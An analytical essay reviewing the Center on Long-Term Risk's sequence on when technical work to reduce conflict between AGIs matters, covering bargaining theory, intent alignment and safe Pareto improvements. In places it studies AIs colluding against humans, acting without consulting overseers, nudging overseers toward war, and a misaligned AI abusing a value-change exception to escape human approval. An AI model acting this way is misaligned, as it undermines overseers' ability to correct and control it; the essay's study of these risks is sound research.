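# The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 sequence on when technical work to reduce AGI conflict matters

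## What the sequence asks and how its argument is built

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people, or more so, across most tasks. If rival companies or states each build one, the systems may end up threatening or fighting each other, as states do. Researchers call this AGI conflict. Their examples range from a "flash war" between AIs, while several are quickly gaining power, to war between whole civilisations.

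In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked whether researchers should work directly on reducing AGI conflict. Many people already work on making AI systems more capable, and others on aligning them, which roughly means getting them to do what their developers or users want. This general work might prevent AGI conflict as a by-product, so Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examined when it would not.

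The sequence was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a UK charity, which dates it to 14 September 2022. It consists of three posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. CLR put the second and third posts on its own site in October, the third under the title *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). The posts were shortened from a longer draft to get them out faster, and they include a warning that the result is "thin on concrete examples and details". The warning is fair, since most of the text consists of definitions and possible cases, with hardly any estimates.

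The public response was small. On the Alignment Forum, the three posts by Clifton and colleagues have vote scores of 16, 11 and 10, and none shows any comments. At least one reader suggested a change in wording on LessWrong, the larger site that carries the same posts. The authors thank sixteen people for comments on drafts, including Allan Dafoe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steve Byrnes, and four more, including Evan Hubinger and Carl Shulman, for comments on a related draft.

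### The premise under examination

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cares about AGI conflict mainly because of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An agent can cause suffering deliberately, for instance by threatening something its opponent cares about and then carrying out the threat. In an account of its work on multi-agent systems, CLR ranks several such deliberate harms among the largest s-risks in expectation and considers more cooperative AI design one of the most promising remedies. Clifton and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses are large enough to be worth thinking about. The forum version adds that the case seems stronger for people who put s-risks first, but the copy on CLR's site omits this remark.

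The sequence questions the premise that AGI conflict could destroy a great deal of value and that working on conflict in particular is a good way to reduce the risk. It attributes this premise to three research agendas. One is CLR's own. Another is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper organised the field around understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions.

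Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, approached the matter through the risk of human extinction. They argued that once a method lets one person direct one powerful AI system, more people and systems will soon be involved, because outsiders will want a share of the control, the makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will build their own. People might manage these systems by ordinary political means, as they managed ozone-destroying chemicals through the Montreal Protocol, or events might move too fast for them, as when competing trading algorithms produced the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle which would happen, but thought it wise to prepare technical solutions in advance either way.

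The premise fits CLR's agenda better than it fits the other two. Dafoe and colleagues chose self-driving cars and pandemic preparedness as their leading examples, not conflict between AGIs. Critch and Krueger expressly declined to rank their twenty-nine research directions. The comparative claim is easier to find in a companion post by Critch, which Clifton and colleagues also link to. Critch wrote there that progress in alignment, which usually concerns one person and one AI, is not enough to ensure humanity's survival. Even that post gives only lukewarm support to conflict-specific work. Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of AI agents that learn by trial and error alongside one another, 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, though he considered cooperation between separately trained agents probably the most useful part of it.

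### What counts as conflict-specific work

Clifton and colleagues consider only technical interventions, not treaties, regulation or other governance measures. They sort the technical work into three classes.

Some technical work to reduce AGI conflict would improve AIs' cooperative capabilities, meaning their ability to avoid conflict that is harmful by their own standards. For example, two AIs might use tools for inspecting each other, so that neither has to guess how strong the other is. Or they might use bargaining protocols in which each side's commitments depend on what the other side commits to. This kind of work doesn't change an agent's preferences, so a selfish agent would still be selfish but better at finding deals.

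A separate class of work would help an AI understand what its overseer, the person or group it acts for, wants from dealings with others. People in negotiations often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them (the "fixed-pie error"). An AI that learned its overseer's preferences by watching it negotiate could mistake this error for a preference and bargain accordingly.

Researchers could also shape the AIs' preferences. The sequence gives the example of choosing training environments that do not select for spite, which is a preference for frustrating what others want for its own sake.

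AIs that get better at cooperating with each other may cooperate against people. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge this risk in a footnote and say that any overall assessment should include it, but they leave it out of their own. This is a large omission, because the researchers whose agendas they examine took the risk seriously. Dafoe and colleagues warned that agents can use cooperative skill to shut others out, and that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. (An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can probably bind itself to carry out a threat.) Critch worried that machines that cooperate better and faster than humans might gradually disenfranchise humans and perhaps replace them.

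### The four claims

The argument also needs a definition of alignment, and the sequence uses a narrow one, intent alignment, which means that an AI is *trying* to do what its overseer wants. The idea comes from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where it applies to an assistant's motives and not its knowledge or ability. If an AI buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges, the AI is still aligned by this definition.

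With that in place, the structure of the argument fits on one line:

$$\text{difference} \Rightarrow (\neg\text{costly} \lor \neg\text{capable}) \land (\neg\text{sufficient} \lor \neg\text{necessary})$$

Conflict-specific work makes a difference only if two conditions hold. First, either conflict is not bad for the AGIs, or they are not capable enough to avoid it. Second, intent alignment is either not sufficient to prevent conflict or not necessary for reducing it.

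The first bracketed part concerns whether AGIs would avoid conflict without help. Conflict is *costly* to them if there is an available alternative that every party would prefer. Suppose two AGIs dispute something worth 100 units to each, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses 10 units by fighting. Each can then expect 40 units from a fight, so both would do better with an even split, which gives them 50 each. Now suppose one of them is spiteful and gets another 30 units of satisfaction from harming the other in a fight. It will refuse any share below 70, and its opponent will refuse any share below 40, but there are only 100 units to divide. A fight would still destroy 20 units of resources, but it would not be costly in this sense, because there is no peaceful split that both would prefer.

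Where conflict *is* costly to the AGIs, one would expect them to try to avoid it, and the remaining question is whether they can. The claim that capabilities are not sufficient means that AGIs may be capable enough to get into such a conflict but not capable enough to avoid it. In private correspondence with the authors, Dafoe used the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the contrary view that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other.

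The other part of the argument compares conflict-specific work with alignment. Intent alignment is not sufficient if AIs that try to do what their overseers want could still get into a conflict that the overseers would reject. Clifton and colleagues also assume that these AIs have whatever capabilities would very likely come with alignment. Without this assumption, the claim that alignment is insufficient would be too easy to establish, since Christiano's definition already allows for an aligned AI that misunderstands its instructions or accidentally builds an unaligned AI. They therefore have to identify particular abilities that a well-meaning AGI might plausibly lack.

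Intent alignment is not necessary for reducing conflict if developers can make an AI less likely to fight even when they have failed to give it the goals they intended. A powerful misaligned AI could be a catastrophe in itself, but according to the sequence, preventing conflict still matters because some outcomes are worse than extinction, and a misaligned AI at war might produce them.

The two claims about alignment apply to different futures. If alignment is sufficient but not necessary for preventing conflict, work aimed specifically at conflict can help only where alignment fails. If alignment is necessary but not sufficient, that work can help only where alignment succeeds. It is redundant in every future only if alignment is both necessary and sufficient.

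The sequence's use of several negatives caused some confusion. It says that conflict reduction won't make a difference if conditions (a) and (b) "don't hold", which could mean that at least one fails or that both do. The reader who replied on LessWrong proposed saying that it will make a difference only if both hold, which is the reading in the formula above. The diagram's caption also omits a "not", so it lists AGIs being *able* to avoid costly conflict among the conditions for the work to matter. The main text leaves little doubt about the intended meaning.

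### Unendorsed conflict

Overseers might order their AGIs to go to war. Neither alignment nor conflict-specific design aims to prevent such wars, because the fault lies in what the humans want. Clifton and colleagues therefore restrict the comparison to *unendorsed* conflict, which is roughly conflict that the overseers would not have approved of if they had thought about it properly.

The posts define unendorsed conflict in different words. In the first, conflict is unendorsed when it results from a series of decisions that no overseer of any of the AIs would approve after suitable reflection. The third considers a single overseer and a single AI, and calls conflict unendorsed if that overseer, on reflection, would not have approved it at the time of the AI's deployment.

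The difference in wording can change whether a conflict counts. One overseer might want a war, and still want it after long thought, while the overseer on the other side would be appalled, and a better-designed AI on the appalled side could have talked its way out. This conflict is not unendorsed under the first post's wording, because one overseer endorses it, so the comparison leaves it out even though technical work might have prevented it. It does count under the third post's wording, at least from the appalled overseer's side.

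The mention of deployment also matters because an AI might slowly change its overseer's values, without meaning any harm, until the overseer approves a war that would once have been unthinkable. Fixing the test at deployment includes that case. The first wording might also include it, but only if "suitable reflection" excludes reflection that the AI has already distorted. The sequence acknowledges that the notion is vague and says it will try to stick to cases where the conflict would obviously fail the test.

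### What an argument of this form can show

Both bracketed conditions are necessary, so technical work on unendorsed conflict would be pointless if either were false. They are not sufficient, because the chance of conflict might still be tiny or the available interventions might not work. The formula also doesn't account for interventions that make things worse.

The claims in brackets are also hard to falsify because they are so weak. They require only that AGIs won't *always* avoid conflict, and one plausible scenario is enough to support that. The super-cooperative hypothesis, that advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating, is compatible with occasional failures. So a sceptic who holds it can accept every step of the argument and still think technical work to reduce conflict is a poor use of time.

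At the end of the third post, Clifton and colleagues conclude from three of the four claims (they don't need the claim that conflict is not costly) that conflict-specific work "could make a difference", but add that alignment research may still be the better choice. In a note on scope in the first post, they write that they expect real disagreements to be about how likely and how large the various conflicts are, how far anyone can influence an AI that is not aligned, and how well particular interventions work compared with alignment, rather than about logical possibility. They compare their contribution to early writing on AI risk, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had to show that misaligned AI was possible before people could argue about the technical reasons to expect it.

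The map is also useful because an objection to one claim rarely counts against all three classes of work. Someone who thinks capable AGIs will always find a deal when one exists can still worry about AGIs so spiteful that no deal exists. That person has a reason to study how training produces such preferences, but little reason to design bargaining tools.

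## Whether capable AGIs would avoid conflict without help

Every party to a costly conflict has a reason to look for an alternative that all of them would prefer. People often fail to find one because they cannot see each other's intentions or bind themselves to a promise. AGIs might be able to do both. An AGI could let its opponent study a copy of it until the opponent was satisfied about what it would do. Two AGIs could also commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton calls this a "value handshake" in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post of the sequence.

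A simple model from game theory illustrates how far such abilities might go. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, they cooperate. Neither can gain by switching, because the other player's program would then defect.

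This kind of ability makes Dafoe's "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" plausible, and some people at CLR are optimistic too. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni wrote that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, though he considered the usual arguments for expecting this weak and overconfident.

### The causes of costly conflict

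In his 1995 paper *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon gave three possible reasons why rational parties would choose an outcome that is worse for all of them. States may have private information about their strength or resolve, and incentives to hide or misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to a deal. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide, such as a holy site.

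Clifton keeps two of Fearon's causes of conflict, private information and the inability to commit, calling them the "informational problem" and the "commitment inability problem", and adds miscoordination. Fearon assumed that the parties settle on an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. In an equilibrium nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and an efficient one wastes nothing. Clifton assumes only that each party does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs about what the other will do may be wrong.

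Clifton takes indivisibility off the list because, without a lottery, a war over an indivisible prize is not "costly" in the sequence's sense. Suppose the AGIs in the earlier dispute over 100 units, who each expect 40 from a fight, cannot divide the prize. Giving all of it to one leaves the other with nothing, so no peaceful outcome is better for both than war. A fair lottery would be worth 50 to each, but the loser would rather fight for 40 than accept nothing. The lottery therefore needs a binding promise, and Clifton treats it as a commitment problem. The post's appendix seems to contradict this reasoning, since it lists indivisibility without the ability to randomise as a cause of costly conflict.

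The appendix also argues informally that the list is complete for agents that maximise expected utility. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that when players know everything about each other, conditional commitments and a shared random device, such as a coin both can see, make efficient equilibria possible, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. If every equilibrium of such a game is wasteful, the players must therefore lack one of these tools. When players don't know everything about each other, private information can also cause waste, but only while somebody cannot or will not disclose it.

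Players can also miss an available efficient equilibrium. Two hunters may each chase a hare because each expects the other to, when together they could have caught a stag. Or the players may not be in equilibrium because they have guessed wrongly about each other. Clifton also allows for an agent that won't cooperate because it fears opponents who punish cooperators, but considers this implausible. The argument seems sound, though the list is complete largely because the category of wrong guesses is so broad. Since conflict here means any inefficiency, the list covers slightly wasteful bargains as well as devastating wars, a limitation Clifton acknowledges.

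### How private information leads to war

Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units, and each loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, in which case A would win 70% of the time, and a 20% chance that B is strong, in which case A would win 30% of the time. B expects to get 20 units from a war if weak and 60 if strong, and accepts any offer at least that good.

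| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | B accepts, A keeps 80 | B fights, A gets 20 | 68 |
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | 40 |

The low offer gives A more on average but carries a one in five chance of war. If B is strong, the war destroys 20 units and leaves A with 20. If A had known B was strong, it would have offered 60 and kept 40. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) analyses a model with this structure, and its formula implies that A will make the low offer in this example whenever it puts the chance of a strong B below two thirds.

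B could try to prove its strength. When proof is easy, this often solves the problem through what economists call unraveling. The strongest parties reveal their strength so that others will give way, then the next strongest have nothing to gain from hiding theirs, and eventually anyone who stays silent is assumed to be weak. But a proof may reveal more than strength. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, inspectors who assess B's army also discover its weak point, which A can then attack. If that attack would reduce B's payoff by 15, a strong B gets 45 if it admits the inspectors and 60 if it refuses them and fights. An AI that can prove its strength only by sharing all its code might face the same choice.

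DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure, in which B's program reveals its information only to a program that has committed to an agreed split and to not exploiting the weak point. They prove a "folk theorem" for such programs, which describes all the payoffs that players could reach in equilibrium. These include every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what that player could secure while the others punished it. These payoffs always include some efficient ones.

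They also show how the programs could work by simulating each other. Two programs that each waited for the other's answer would never finish, so each cooperates and reveals its information unconditionally with a small probability $\epsilon$, which breaks the loop. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. A cheat can gain at most

$$\delta=\bar u\left((1-\epsilon)^{-2}-1\right),$$

where $\bar u$ is the largest payoff available to any player. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, that is about 2% of $\bar u$.

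The theorem establishes that efficient equilibria exist, but there may be many of them, so Clifton is too quick to conclude from it that if agents fail to disclose conditionally, disclosure must have been infeasible. In the example, A would like B to get 20 if weak and 60 if strong, which gives A 72 on average. B would prefer shares that match its odds of winning, 30 if weak and 70 if strong. That gives A only 62, less than the 68 it expects from gambling, so A would accept only if B's program were committed to fighting otherwise. Two AGIs with perfect disclosure tools could therefore still commit to different deals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes the same gap in earlier research on such programs, which studied equilibria but not failures to coordinate on one.

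### What spite does to the example

If B is weak and A knows it, any share for B between 20 and 40 suits both better than war, since A expects 60 from fighting. Now let B be spiteful, so that it subtracts half of A's payoff from its own. War is worth $20-30=-10$ to this B, and a peaceful share $x$ is worth $x-\tfrac12(100-x)$. B now holds out for about 27, and the range shrinks to 27–40. If B cares only about harming A, the range closes to the single point 40, where neither side gains anything from peace. (The spiteful AI in the earlier example left no deal at all because it enjoyed only the harm done in a fight. This B is just as happy to hurt A at the bargaining table.)

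Spite also makes the informational problem worse. If B has the milder kind of spite whether it is weak or strong, the low offer is A's better bet until the probability that B is strong reaches three quarters, up from two thirds without spite.

Clifton calls such preferences conflict-prone ("conflict-seeking" in the forum version). They also include a taste for risk and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Clifton considers the extreme forms unlikely and worries more about milder ones, which training might produce and which make every other cause of conflict worse. Better disclosure would reveal a spiteful preference but wouldn't remove it, so optimism about AGIs' capabilities gives little reason to expect them to avoid this kind of conflict.

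### Whether AGIs could inspect and bind themselves in time

Much of the optimistic case depends on AGIs being able to inspect each other. Readers asked how an AGI could verify that it had been given a true copy of its opponent, and one of the sequence's authors conceded that the optimistic case can be overstated. In their paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton had recognised the difficulty of showing that the code an agent shares actually governs its behaviour. They suggest putting copies of the agents into a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report back only what the agents' programs have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send more, the box deletes its contents. This would prevent leaks, but it doesn't by itself show that the copy in the box matches the agent outside.

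Later researchers raised similar doubts. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent may be able to change its code after inspection, and that opponents may not be able to inspect all of it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that requiring agents to reveal source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton had also warned about incompatibility, because two separately trained neural networks may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate in advance.

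Even if AGIs could in principle inspect each other, they might not be able to when they need to. Clifton worries most about the early period, when several AIs are quickly gaining power. An AGI might know how to build a more transparent successor, but if the work is slow, it could fall dangerously behind a rival that skips it. AIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent. Such AIs might be no better than people at solving informational and commitment problems.

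Some computational limits may also never go away. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that an opponent could discover it only through simulations that take a lot of computing power. The opponent might also be unable to confirm that it had learned the real private information.

The arguments about early dangers seem more persuasive than the computational one. To make a deal, AGIs need only estimate each other well enough to find terms within the bargaining range, and that range widens as war becomes more destructive. Someone can accept the early dangers and still be optimistic about mature AGIs, but they have to explain how AGIs would get through the early period without a catastrophe or an irreversible mistake.

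Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied Fearon's model to war between AIs and people and reached a gloomy conclusion. AI capabilities are hard to measure, which makes disagreement about the odds more likely, and they may rise in sudden jumps. Suppose, for example, that A would beat B 70% of the time today but only 30% of the time next year. A can expect 60 from fighting now, and next year B will refuse any deal that leaves A with more than 40. B would promise A 65 today to avoid a war, but once B is stronger, nothing would force it to keep that promise. Goldstein's conclusion applies only partly to conflicts between AGIs, because people cannot let others inspect their minds, as AGIs might. Sudden jumps in capability could still upset a bargain between AGIs, unless they could bind themselves to it in advance.

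### Incompatible commitments

The ability to make binding commitments can itself cause conflict. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. The demands would then add up to 120% of the resource, and neither successor could back down.

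This can happen to agents that reason well. Suppose a fight is worth 20 to each of two AIs. An AI that has not locked in a demand will accept 40 from one that has, and two uncommitted AIs split the resource evenly. Locking in yields 60 if the other AI has not locked in and 20 if it has, while waiting yields 50 and 40 in the same two cases. Locking in therefore has the higher expected payoff for an AI that thinks the chance of the other locking in is below one third. If both put that chance at one fifth, both lock in and get 20 each, though they would have got 50 each if both had waited.

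Here neither AI has hidden its strength, and both can make commitments that hold. Clifton suggests conditional commitments that send the parties to another round of bargaining if their demands clash, and to a further round if the new demands clash too. Safe Pareto improvements could serve as a similar failsafe. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

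Making commitments more credible can also encourage threats. For example, an AI might threaten to inflict a loss of 40 on a target unless the target gives up 20. If the AI carries out refused threats 30% of the time, the target expects to lose 12 by refusing, which is less than 20, so it refuses. If the AI carries them out 60% of the time, the expected loss rises to 24, so the target gives in. Because threats now benefit the AI, there will probably be more of them, including some against targets that never give in.

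For this reason Clifton doubts that giving AGIs slightly better tools for commitment and disclosure would reduce the total losses from conflict, even if perfect tools would eliminate informational and commitment problems. The post reports that some of CLR's internal game-theoretic models support this, but it doesn't present them, so it is hard to judge how often better tools would fail to help. Even the possibility weakens the case for work on commitment devices, one of the more obvious things for a researcher in this area to build.

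### Whether better decision theory solves bargaining

When DiGiovanni presented the 2026 agenda on LessWrong, Mikhail Samin objected that smart agents would solve the bargaining problem anyway if they used logical decision theories. Under these theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in other agents' predictions. Samin linked to his earlier post, *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, which describes a policy he credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

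The policy is to accept unfair demands just rarely enough that the other side would do better by making a fair one. Suppose someone has $10 to divide, offers you $4, and gets nothing if you refuse. You consider $5 fair, so you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount a fair offer would have left them. In the example of the AIs above, an AI following this policy would concede to a locked-in demand for 60 slightly less than three quarters of the time, so the aggressor would expect just under the 50 it could have had. According to Samin, it doesn't matter whether the other side committed first, because an agent can respond in the same way whenever it learns of the commitment.

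DiGiovanni answered that this deters only opponents who know about the policy. An opponent who expects a different policy may commit to a threat, and learning the truth afterwards doesn't undo the commitment. Against such an opponent, an AI following Samin's policy in the example would fight a little over a quarter of the time.

DiGiovanni's 2023 post had already argued more generally that an agent that commits to fair demands makes its policy independent of its opponent's, because otherwise the opponent could exploit it. The opponent can reason the same way and make an unconditional demand, hoping that others will adapt. "Updateless" agents, which choose as if they had not yet learned anything that would weaken their bargaining position, have the same problem. If two of them ignore each other's demands, each still has to guess what the other will do, and they may start from different guesses.

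Samin's view would still hold if nearly all capable agents independently arrived at the same policy. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. AGIs may have to bargain over high stakes before they are extremely capable, and two agents with the same decision theory can still model a situation differently. There may also be no single best way to bargain, since what works depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and AGIs with different histories may expect different opponents. These are good reasons to doubt that capable AGIs are guaranteed to avoid conflict, but they don't show that conflict would be common. DiGiovanni expects hawkish demands to be the exception, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand, which makes it less risky.

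## Whether intent alignment makes conflict-specific work redundant

Even if capable AGIs could blunder into conflicts they would rather avoid, work to prevent those conflicts might be redundant if developers align the AGIs. An AI that is trying to do what its overseer wants has good reason to ask before taking an irreversible step such as starting a war, which gives an overseer who doesn't want the war a chance to say no.

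Clifton and colleagues accept in the third post of their sequence that much of the work that would prevent conflict is already alignment research. If an AI acquires a preference for conflict from its training data, against its developers' wishes, it is misaligned. One of the remedies they suggest combines two methods that alignment researchers already work on: adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to do better on them, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

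The rest of the work could perhaps wait for AI assistants. Aligned AGIs could probably research bargaining much faster than people can, and help thoughtful overseers reach conclusions that would otherwise take years. Critics on LessWrong add that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to be good at bargaining, so it's unlikely to need people to teach it the mathematics.

### What has to go wrong

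Clifton and colleagues answer with a division that they take from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. On this view, an AI avoids doing anything its developers would consider catastrophic if it is both intent-aligned and "capability robust", meaning that it performs well by its own standards once it is deployed. They then ask which parts of capability robustness an AI needs to avoid unendorsed conflict, and whether those parts would come with intent alignment. For AGIs that are intent-aligned, their answer has this structure:

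$$\text{unendorsed conflict} \Rightarrow (\text{missing capability} \lor \text{misread preferences}) \land \text{failed consultation}$$

In an example from Clifton and colleagues, the missing capability is a cooperative one: the AI is built so that it cannot solve a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Two programs that can read each other can cooperate in this game, but an AI might have no way to show its program to an opponent or to commit to following it. Both sides would then defect. The AI's overseer may have wanted cooperation, and the AI may have wanted it on the overseer's behalf, but asking the overseer won't give the AI an ability that its developers left out.

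An AI can also misunderstand what its overseer wants from dealings with others. Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units, as in the earlier example, and A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A can offer 20, which only a weak B accepts, or 60, which B always accepts. If war costs A's overseer 10 units, the low offer is worth 50 on average and the high offer 40, so A should make the low offer. If war costs the overseer 40, the low offer is worth only 35. An AI that underestimates how much its overseer minds war, putting the cost at 10 instead of 40, will therefore make the low offer and take an even chance of war when its overseer would prefer the high offer.

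That mistake concerns what Clifton and colleagues call object-level preferences. They also consider preferences about how to think, such as how an overseer would want to reflect on a complicated bargaining problem before choosing an approach. These seem harder for an AI to learn, because most overseers have probably never formed a view.

Needing two failures at once is reassuring only if the failures are fairly independent. If an AI misjudges one dispute in ten and consultation independently fails in one in ten, both failures occur in one dispute in a hundred. But a sudden crisis could cause both, by giving the AI too little time to think and its overseer too little time to answer. In the worst case, the failures always occur together, and one dispute in ten goes wrong.

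Part of the disagreement is also about what the word "alignment" covers. Many people would include learning an overseer's preferences about bargaining, and under that definition the sequence's argument for separate work is somewhat weaker. But whether anyone does the work matters more than what it is called, and general alignment research could easily neglect a problem that arises only when several powerful AIs interact.

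### When asking the overseer doesn't help

The most obvious obstacle to an AI consulting its overseers is speed. If rival AIs can attack within seconds, an AI that stops to ask may lose before it gets an answer. Its overseers can foresee this, so competition may push them to let it act alone. The overseers might also be unreachable or dead.

Sometimes the AI won't realize it should ask its overseer, perhaps because it is confident in a wrong reading of the overseer's wishes or treats a dangerous commitment as routine planning. For example, it might instruct a successor to hold out for 60% of a resource without recognizing that this could start a war. By the time another AI's demand turns out to be incompatible, the successor may be unable to back down, even if the overseer objects.

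Overseers can also give bad answers. Competition leaves them less time to deliberate and rewards those who deliberate least, a problem that Paul Christiano has written about and that Clifton and colleagues mention. The AI's own advice may have changed their judgement too. In one of the sequence's cases, an AI adviser makes its overseers more hawkish, perhaps only by answering repeated questions about what a rival could do to them, and they say yes when it asks whether to fight.

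A defender of the redundancy view could reply that a sensible AI would ask its overseer in advance what they would want in a crisis, much as governments leave standing orders for submarine commanders. This seems right, and it would deal with many of the problems of speed and distance. But the AI would have to foresee the crisis, and the overseer would need to have a good answer ready, which someone would still have to work out.

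### Leaving the work to AI assistants

Aligned AIs might work out how to avoid conflict themselves. Clifton and colleagues treat this as an important objection but give several reasons to start earlier. People or early AIs may lock in a way of bargaining before good AI assistants exist. The first dangerous disputes may come too soon after such assistants arrive. And people who have already studied the problems will be better prepared to use the assistants.

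William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader argument of this kind about rapid AI progress. Forethought's *Our research* summarises their argument as saying that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and require people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that people cannot always delegate these decisions to future AI systems.

Waiting can also eliminate opportunities for agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows the outcome. For example, two states might each have an even chance of getting a new resource, and both might prefer a guaranteed half to the gamble. If they wait until wise AI advisers can tell them who will get it, the winner will no longer have a reason to share. This supports early work on bargaining, but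 it also makes it harder to give advice, since "avoid early commitments" would rule out some good ones.

Clifton and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say that researchers should give less priority to questions that AI assistants could probably answer later, and more to how people should use those assistants to reduce conflict. Accordingly, the first research direction they recommend is to develop a manual for the overseers of aligned AGIs, explaining how to keep the AIs from locking in bad commitments and how to protect AI-assisted deliberation from corruption. Its instructions might even include preventing some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

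### Bargaining as before, with cheaper failures

CLR has since narrowed this broad aim to one family of bargaining methods. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, sets out a plan to keep these methods available to future AIs.

These are the safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) mentioned earlier as a failsafe against incompatible commitments. To define them more exactly, let $p$ be the list of programs that the agents would have used, and let $f$ be a change to those programs. Then $f$ is an SPI if

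$$u_i(f(p)) \ge u_i(p)$$

for every agent $i$ and every list $p$ in the range under consideration, where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. The inequality allows for cases in which an agent gains nothing, but no agent may lose.

The oldest example is the surrogate goal. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. Suppose B demands 20 units from A and threatens to destroy A's power stations if A refuses. If B did so, A would lose 40 units and B would lose 10. A gives in 70% of the time, and B always carries out the threat when A refuses. A then hands its affairs to a successor that also hates to see B burn a certain heap of worthless tokens. B would lose only 9 units by burning them. The successor gives in to a threat against the tokens as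 often as A gave in to the threat against the power stations.

| B threatens to | B's expected gain | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| destroy the power stations | 11 | 26 |
| burn the tokens | 11.3 | 14 |

B prefers to threaten the tokens because that threat takes fewer resources to carry out. A still loses 20 units whenever its successor gives in, but nobody destroys its power stations.

Another kind of SPI replaces a real war with a simulated one. The agents make the same demands as before, and if bargaining fails, they honour the result of the simulation. DiGiovanni also gives a bleaker example, in which two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could keep its demand but add that, if the other makes a similar offer, both will try to seize power without using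 the device. The outcome would still be dreadful, but better for both than if the device were used.

Unlike other proposals for reducing conflict, these methods don't require the agents to agree on what is fair, which even advanced AIs may fail to do. Because their demands stay the same, the change by itself doesn't make the agents easier to exploit or their demands more likely to clash.

Expecting an SPI could still change what agents demand. An AI that knows a failed negotiation will end in a simulation has less to fear from asking too much, so its opponent may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two possible safeguards. The AI could make the same demand it would have made if the other side had declined the SPI, or the demand it would have chosen if it had known beforehand that the other side would decline. These demands can differ. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not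 its opponent takes part, but only because it expected the opponent to take part when it chose that figure. If it had expected a refusal, it would have chosen 50%. Researchers have not agreed on whether the second safeguard is necessary.

Theory gives some reason to expect agents to adopt SPIs voluntarily. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* proves that, under mild conditions on their beliefs, players always prefer programs that can renegotiate after a failure. Under similar conditions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. The two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 and get 20 from the resulting fight could then secure at least 40 each. The proof assumes that the players commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. One of the paper's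 algorithms also needs to be fixed, because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which makes it exploitable.

### How AIs could lose the option

DiGiovanni worries mainly about "lock-out", in which early decisions by people or AIs make it impossible to use an SPI later, or remove the other side's reason to agree to one. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot possibly check with humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The risk may be larger than that, because the exception lets the AI judge whether it can reach anyone and whether a new goal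 counts as a surrogate, and a misaligned AI might abuse both judgements.

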